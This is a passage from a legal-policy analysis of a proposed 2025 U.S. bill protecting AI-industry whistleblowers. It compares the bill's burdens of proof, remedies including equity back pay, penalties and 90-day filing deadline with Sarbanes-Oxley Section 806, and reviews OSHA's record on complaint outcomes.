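Their reply also gives an example where the definition could decide the outcome. Sarah's only job is serving one customer. She reports a fraud and her employer thanks her, but the customer hears about the report and leaves, and the employer dismisses her because it has no work for her. Under the broad definition, her report contributed to the dismissal and the employer must defend itself. Under UBS's reading, her claim fails at the first step because the report was not one of the employer's reasons.

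Anand and colleagues expect the employer to win at the second step, because it would have dismissed Sarah whatever the customer's reason for leaving. This is less certain than they suggest, because the second step depends on what would have happened without the report, and the customer might then have stayed. An AI developer could face the same problem if an evaluator's warning led a customer to cancel the contract that paid for the evaluator's team.

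The Supreme Court denied Murray's second petition, No. 25-264, on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge ordered a full retrial. Law360 reported that the parties then agreed to settle and that the judge dismissed the case on March 12. Murray had lost his job 14 years earlier.

### Consequences for the 2025 bill

The 2024 ruling should help AI workers if the bill passes, because the bill also forbids employers to "discriminate" against someone "because of" a disclosure. The 2025 ruling creates a risk because the bill uses the AIR21 test, and courts disagree about what that test means. A Google DeepMind employee in New York could face a stricter definition of "contributing factor" than an OpenAI employee in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Congress could avoid this by defining the term in the bill as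 a factor that helped cause the employer's action to any degree, alone or with other factors.

Section 806 expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof to cases in court. The bill before the U.S. Senate applies them to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor". Its clause on court cases provides for a jury and sets time limits but does not mention burdens of proof, an omission that may be accidental. Gitau and colleagues list the contributing-factor test among the bill's strengths without noting this difference from Section 806.

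An employer could argue that the ordinary rule applies in court. When a statute forbids an action taken "because of" something and sets no other test, the Supreme Court usually requires proof that the action would not have happened without that reason. It applied this rule to the retaliation ban in the main federal employment discrimination law in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). If a court agreed with the employer, the evaluator in the example would lose there on the same evidence that would win at the Labor Department.

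The worker could reasonably answer that the court case grows out of the Labor Department complaint and leads to the same remedies, and that Congress is unlikely to have wanted the test to change after 180 days. The Anti-Money Laundering Act also ties the burdens to Labor Department complaints, yet Anand and colleagues count it among the laws that use the AIR21 test. But there is no reason to leave the point to litigation when one sentence copied from Section 806 would settle it. If the sponsors have to reintroduce the bill in 2027, they can add the sentence then.

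### A presumption of retaliation within 90 days

Gitau and colleagues would go further and borrow an idea from California's SB 497: if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected disclosure, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. They argue that cause is hard to prove even when the punishment soon follows the disclosure, and that the best laws elsewhere do not make workers prove it. UBS dismissed Murray less than two months after his first report, so the presumption would have covered him.

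The main argument against the 90-day presumption is that timing is weak evidence in the cases where it matters most. In a company-wide layoff, the presumption would cover anyone who had raised a concern in the previous three months, including people the company had already decided to dismiss. Scalia and colleagues argue that layoffs are a legitimate reason for a dismissal even when it comes soon after a disclosure. A worker who expects to lose her job could also file a warning to gain protection, although the warning would still have to meet the reasonable belief standard. A careful employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to dismiss a worker.

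The presumption might also help workers less than its supporters hope. Under the general federal rules of evidence, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it, and the worker still has to persuade the jury. An employer could probably meet that requirement by pointing to a staff cut, unless the statute required more.

The proposed text applies the presumption when an employer takes "any action prohibited" by the bill, but the bill only prohibits actions taken because of a disclosure, which is what the presumption is meant to establish. The text also does not require that the employer knew of the disclosure, so the presumption could apply after a confidential report to Congress that no manager had heard about.

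The 1989 law offers a more modest solution. It expressly allows federal employees to prove a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. AIR21 has no such provision, and the Second Circuit treated its absence as a sign that Section 806 requires more. Adding the provision to the 2025 bill would help the worker meet the first step without setting a fixed deadline, and the employer could still prove its case at the second.

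### Back pay and equity

The 2025 bill keeps Section 806's remedies but doubles the back pay, as Dodd-Frank does. For AI workers, the value of doubling depends on whether "back pay" includes equity.

According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The table shows what an engineer on that pay, half of it in equity, could recover after 18 months out of work, before interest and other damages.

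| What counts as back pay | Section 806 (single) | 2025 bill (double) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $417,750 | $835,500 |
| Cash and equity | $835,500 | $1,671,000 |

If a court counts only cash, the bill's double back pay equals what she would have earned had she kept her job. The doubling only replaces the missing equity, so it adds no deterrent. If 57% of her pay were equity, she would recover about $718,500, less than she lost.

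The law is unsettled on unvested equity, meaning shares or options that an employee receives only by staying until a set date. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed" to the worker. An employer can argue that it never owed her equity that had not vested. She can answer that she would have stayed long enough to receive it if the company had not dismissed her. She can recover lost salary for the same reason.

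Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows recovery of unvested equity, but they warn that courts have called such losses speculative. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages, though that decision concerned state law and does not settle what "back pay" means in a federal statute. A court might also award the equity as ordinary compensation and double only the cash, which would give the engineer $1,253,250.

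Their amendment would expressly include "equity or equity-like compensation" in the back pay that the bill doubles. That would settle whether back pay includes equity, but not how to value it. Shares in a private company may have no market price, and the price of a newly listed company's shares can change greatly between the dismissal and the judgment. A drafter should choose a valuation date and say what happens to equity due to vest after the judgment, which is not yet back pay but may be the largest part of the loss.

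Back pay, even when doubled, also gives little to workers who quickly find new jobs, because courts normally subtract what they have earned elsewhere. An engineer whom a competitor hires within a month has almost no back pay to double, however blatant the retaliation.

### Reinstatement, visas and penalties

Reinstatement matters most when it comes quickly. Gitau and colleagues want the Labor Department to be able to ask a court for an order protecting the worker while the case continues. The AIR21 procedure already offers something similar. If the department finds that a complaint has merit, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement, and an employer's objection does not suspend the reinstatement. The bill adopts that procedure, so the amendment Gitau and colleagues propose would mainly add a court's backing.

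Even a generous award may come too late for a foreign worker. Someone on an H-1B visa, which depends on the employer's sponsorship, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew sponsorship in response to a disclosure. A worker who made a credible showing of this would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

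They also propose penalties, because compensation alone costs a large developer very little. The largest sum in the table, $1,671,000, is less than 0.03% of the $6 billion that one company they mention spends on stock compensation each year. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organization. A company with revenue of $5 billion could pay $50 million, about 60 times the engineer's full back pay. Alphabet could pay billions of dollars for the same act, so Congress would need to tell the Labor Department how to set a proportionate amount.

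The criminal proposal needs more work. Sarbanes-Oxley already makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense. Gitau and colleagues would add a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year in prison, for knowingly and willfully violating the bill with intent to retaliate. The maximum would rise to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. But the bill's main purpose is to protect warnings of that kind, so the aggravated offense would apply to many ordinary cases. Limiting it to threats or violence, which the proposal also covers, would reserve the heavier sentence for the worst conduct.

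## Deciding who hears the complaint: the Labor Department's record

A worker must persuade the Labor Department, a judge or a jury before she gets any of these remedies, and Section 806 requires her to start with the department. In October 2002 the Labor Secretary assigned the investigations to OSHA (Federal Register, 2002). OSHA is better known for inspecting factories and building sites, and commentators doubted that its staff could understand disputes about securities and accounting. The agency answered that it already enforced thirteen other whistleblower laws. The same doubt would arise under the 2025 bill, because investigators would have to judge whether an engineer had good reason to think a model was dangerous.

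### The path of a complaint

A worker has 180 days to file, counted from the retaliation or from when she learned of it. Congress originally allowed 90 days and doubled the period in 2010. She cannot file anonymously, because OSHA has to examine what the employer did to her, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

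OSHA then tells the employer and the SEC about the complaint. According to law professor Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), OSHA will investigate only if the complaint shows a protected disclosure, an employer who knew of it, a punishment, and circumstances that suggest a link between the disclosure and the punishment. The employer has 20 days to respond and can end the case before an investigation if its evidence is clear and convincing. Otherwise OSHA investigates, and its rules call for written findings within 60 days of the complaint. By fiscal 2005, the average investigation was taking 127 days.

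Either side may object to the findings within 30 days and get a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the department but does not defer to OSHA. The loser can ask the Administrative Review Board to take the case, and can then appeal to a federal appeals court. If nobody objects in time, OSHA's findings become the department's final decision. A worker who receives OSHA's dismissal of her complaint on July 15 has until August 14 to ask for a hearing. If she misses that deadline because she plans to sue instead, she also loses the right to sue.

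A reinstatement order takes effect despite the employer's objection, but enforcing it is harder. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit set aside a trial judge's decision to enforce an order that a company had refused to obey. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why, and a third dissented. This makes the proposal by Gitau and colleagues to let the department ask a court for interim protection more useful than it first appears. The rules Moberly describes also made an exception when the employer showed that a worker was a "security risk". An AI developer would be tempted to say that about anyone who had disclosed details of an unreleased model.

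A worker who uses the kick-out can have a jury decide the case from the start, but she loses that right if she has delayed the department in bad faith. The employer has no equivalent right. Because the department's decision is not final until the last internal appeal is over, almost any worker whose case is still pending after 180 days can use the kick-out, even if OSHA has dismissed her complaint.

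### What happened to the complaints

Moberly used freedom-of-information requests to collect every Section 806 decision from the first three years and coded the reasons for each. There were more than 700 decisions across investigations and hearings. Some earlier studies of employment cases had used only published decisions, which may not be typical. Workers filed 491 complaints in those years. OSHA resolved 361 of them and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges decided 93 appeals and found for the worker in 6, or 6.5%.

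The rate did not improve. Labor Department figures up to May 2011 show 21 merit findings against 1,211 dismissals. For fiscal 2018 to 2023, the yearly tables published by OSHA add up to 803 Section 806 determinations:

| Outcome at OSHA | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Settled outside OSHA's own process | 124 | 15% |
| Kicked out to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
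| Settled through OSHA's process | 32 | 4% |
| Merit finding | 9 | 1% |

These are the latest public figures for Section 806 alone. OSHA revised its entry in the government's data catalog in March 2026, but the entry still links to the 2023 table.

OSHA counts both kinds of settlement, along with merit findings, as positive outcomes for the worker. By that measure, 165 of the 803 determinations, or 21%, were positive. The figure is hard to interpret because the tables don't give the settlement terms, which may range from two years' pay to only a neutral reference. In an earlier audit, published in 2009, GAO concluded that OSHA's data somewhat overstated how often whistleblowers got a favorable result. Withdrawals are ambiguous too, since a worker may have given up or found a better job. The kick-outs are unfinished cases, and some of them may be among the strongest, because a worker with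 good evidence and a lawyer has the most reason to want a jury.

OSHA settlements have one advantage for a worker who still has something to report. OSHA officials told GAO that they will not close a case if the settlement restricts her from giving information to the government.

### Why so few workers win

Moberly's main explanation is that officials read the law narrowly. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of cases on legal grounds, without deciding whether the disclosure had led to the punishment, and the judges did the same in 95% of the cases that workers lost before them. Many of these workers worked for private subsidiaries or contractors. Others missed the 90-day filing deadline, which accounted for 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before the judges.

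This explanation was good in 2007 but is no longer sufficient. Congress has since doubled the filing deadline and extended coverage to subsidiaries, and the review board has relaxed its test for what counts as a report of fraud. If narrow readings had been the main obstacle, these changes should have made merit findings more common. Merit findings instead became rarer, even when the 9 merit findings are compared only with the 466 dismissals, leaving out settlements, withdrawals and kick-outs.

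From 2018 to 2023, OSHA reached merit findings in about 1% of determinations under the other laws it enforces, taken together, almost exactly the rate for Section 806. Airline workers, whose statute, AIR21, supplied Section 806's procedure, received merit findings in 13 of 484 determinations, or just under 3%. Since these laws protect very different kinds of report, the low rate probably reflects the process, or retaliation claims in general, more than Section 806's focus on fraud. Widening the list of protected subjects, as the 2025 bill does, would let more AI employees file complaints but would not necessarily help them win.

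Moberly also argues that OSHA applied the burdens of proof wrongly. When OSHA reached the question of causation, it found for the worker only 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judges. This gap is surprising because OSHA needs only reasonable cause to find for a worker, while a judge must be persuaded that the claim is more likely true than not. But the judges found for workers only six times in total, so the 55.6% must be five wins in nine cases. Those nine cases are too few to show how OSHA should have decided the other 120 or so, and they are unusual because they had survived every legal objection.

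There is better evidence that the investigations were poor. The Labor Department's inspector general examined cases from the year ending in October 2009 under Section 806 and two other laws. About 80% of the investigations failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. GAO's 2009 audit found that there was no reliable data on how long cases took and that investigators wanted more training and legal help with complicated statutes. OSHA may have improved since these audits, but they cover a period in which it dismissed hundreds of Section 806 complaints.

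Employers' lawyers would say that most of the claims are weak. Some must be, because a complaint to OSHA costs little and a worker can file one without a lawyer. The outcome data do not show whether most are. A complaint dismissed as late may have had merit, and a dismissal after a careless investigation is weak evidence against the claim. The win rate also leaves out workers who never complained and managers who kept a critic on the payroll for fear of a lawsuit. If the law deterred retaliation perfectly, OSHA might receive only doubtful cases.

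### Staff, delays and a possible move

OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* has more recent figures, but only for all its whistleblower laws combined. In fiscal 2025 the agency accepted 3,352 complaints for investigation and completed 3,245 investigations. Special teams worked through the oldest cases, and the average age of a pending case fell from 187 days to 151. That is progress, but 151 days is still two and a half times the 60 days in the rules. The target for fiscal 2026 is less ambitious, at 260 days. A worker could have been in court for months by then.

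OSHA managed this with the equivalent of 141 full-time whistleblower staff. The figure for fiscal 2026 is 114, and the request for 2027 is 76. The second cut is entirely due to a White House budget plan to move most of OSHA's whistleblower laws to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep workplace safety complaints, about 70% of the total, and give up 24 other laws, including Section 806.

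Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicting that "those other cases are going to rot" in a smaller office. The staffing figures only partly support him. The plan would transfer a third of the staff (38 of 114) to handle about 30% of the complaints, so the move itself would not leave fewer people per case. But the program had already lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and the new office would also handle discrimination complaints against federal contractors and from the department's own employees. Many workers file under a safety law and another law at once, and they could face two investigations.

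Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Labor Secretary could probably make the transfer without Congress. The 2025 bill sends complaints to "the Secretary of Labor" and does not mention OSHA, so AI employees' complaints could go to the new office too. The bill provides no money for investigators at OSHA or the new office.

Moberly suggested three alternatives to OSHA: letting workers sue immediately, starting with an administrative law judge, or having the SEC investigate. The SEC's record since then counts against the third option. Dodd-Frank gave the SEC the power to punish retaliation, but GAO reports that the SEC brought only five such cases between 2011 and November 2024. The SEC also cannot get a worker's job back, although it can fine the company.

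### Whether protection or money makes people report

A law against retaliation is also meant to encourage people to speak up, but complaint numbers are a poor guide to whether it does. Section 806 complaints fell from 235 in fiscal 2008 to 106 in fiscal 2023, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*, even though Congress had widened the law in between. Employees may have been reporting less fraud, or employers may have been punishing fewer of those who reported it. Some workers may also have preferred Dodd-Frank, which let them go straight to court until the Supreme Court restricted it in 2018.

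*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of the subject. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them. The figure was 41% in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a whistleblower can often claim a share of what it recovers, and 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to come forward, although false medical bills may also be easier for ordinary employees to recognize than false accounts. The sample ends two years after Section 806 became law, too soon to measure the effect of protection alone.

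The SEC's award program, which Congress created in 2010, pays people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It made awards to 374 people in fiscal 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's yearly figures. Nobody knows how many of them would have come forward without the prospect of an award. Most recipients in 2016 had already raised the problem inside their companies, so the money may have affected whether they also reported it to the government, but probably not whether they reported it at all. Officials told GAO that award programs also attract many submissions that don't qualify but that staff must still process.

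The 2025 bill offers whistleblowers no award, and the SEC's model would be hard to copy. The SEC pays them a percentage of the penalties it collects, but an engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law may prevent a disaster without producing any penalty. To reward such warnings, Congress would have to pay fixed sums from some other fund and decide who judges what each warning was worth. Limiting awards to reports of legal violations would be simpler, but it would reward the reports that already have the most protection.

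GAO also interviewed specialists from six organizations that advise whistleblowers or employers. It chose them for their experience, so their answers are informed opinion. Most stressed fear of retaliation and the importance of a reporting channel that employees trust to be confidential. Two mentioned the cost of a lawyer, and one thought the prospect of being shut out of a whole field deterred employees more than trouble with their current employer. That fear is reasonable in AI, where a few companies do most of the advanced work. The bill forbids an employer to blacklist a former employee, but it does not stop a competitor from refusing to hire her, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker.

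### The 90-day trap in the 2025 bill

The 2025 bill copies Section 806's route from the Labor Department to court, but not its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the department. For those complaints, the text before the U.S. Senate adopts the "rules and procedures" of AIR21, which gives a worker 90 days from the violation to file. The only exceptions to those rules concern notice to the people accused and remedies. The bill's own limits of three, six and ten years all apply to court actions.

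Suppose an AI developer dismisses an engineer on March 1. She would have until August 28 to complain under Section 806, but only until May 30 under the bill. If she files under the bill on May 30 and the department has not decided by November 26, 180 days later, she can go to court, with more than two years left before the three-year limit expires. If she first talks to a lawyer in mid-June, she is already too late to complain, and the three-year limit doesn't help her, because the bill lets an employee sue only if the department has failed to decide her complaint in time.

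She could argue, though only weakly, that Congress would not have written a three-year limit for people who had to act within 90 days. Even with a 90-day deadline, the longer limit stops a worker from leaving a complaint at the department for years and then suing. The bill's silence on a deadline for complaints is also harder to explain away because Section 806 states one. A judge might excuse a late filing in special circumstances, but Moberly found that this rarely happened.

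The likely cause is a drafting accident. The bill's three-, six- and ten-year limits match those in Dodd-Frank, where they make sense because a worker can sue without going to the Labor Department. The bill, however, requires a complaint to the department first. Advocates who say the bill gives workers at least three years are therefore describing only the second stage, the lawsuit. Even there, three years is normally the maximum, because the time runs from when the worker knew the important facts and the six-year limit also applies.

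AI employees would therefore have 90 days to file, half as long as accountants have now. Many of the workers in Moberly's study lost because they missed the same deadline. Ninety days is short for someone negotiating over equity, looking for a lawyer and perhaps trying to keep a visa. The Senate amendment to the defense bill may have the same problem, since Sayidali and colleagues call it "nearly identical" to the 2025 bill. Its drafters should check the deadline for complaints separately from the deadline for lawsuits. Copying Section 806's sentence on filing would give workers 180 days. If the sponsors want workers to have three years, they need to apply that limit to the complaint or let workers go directly to court.
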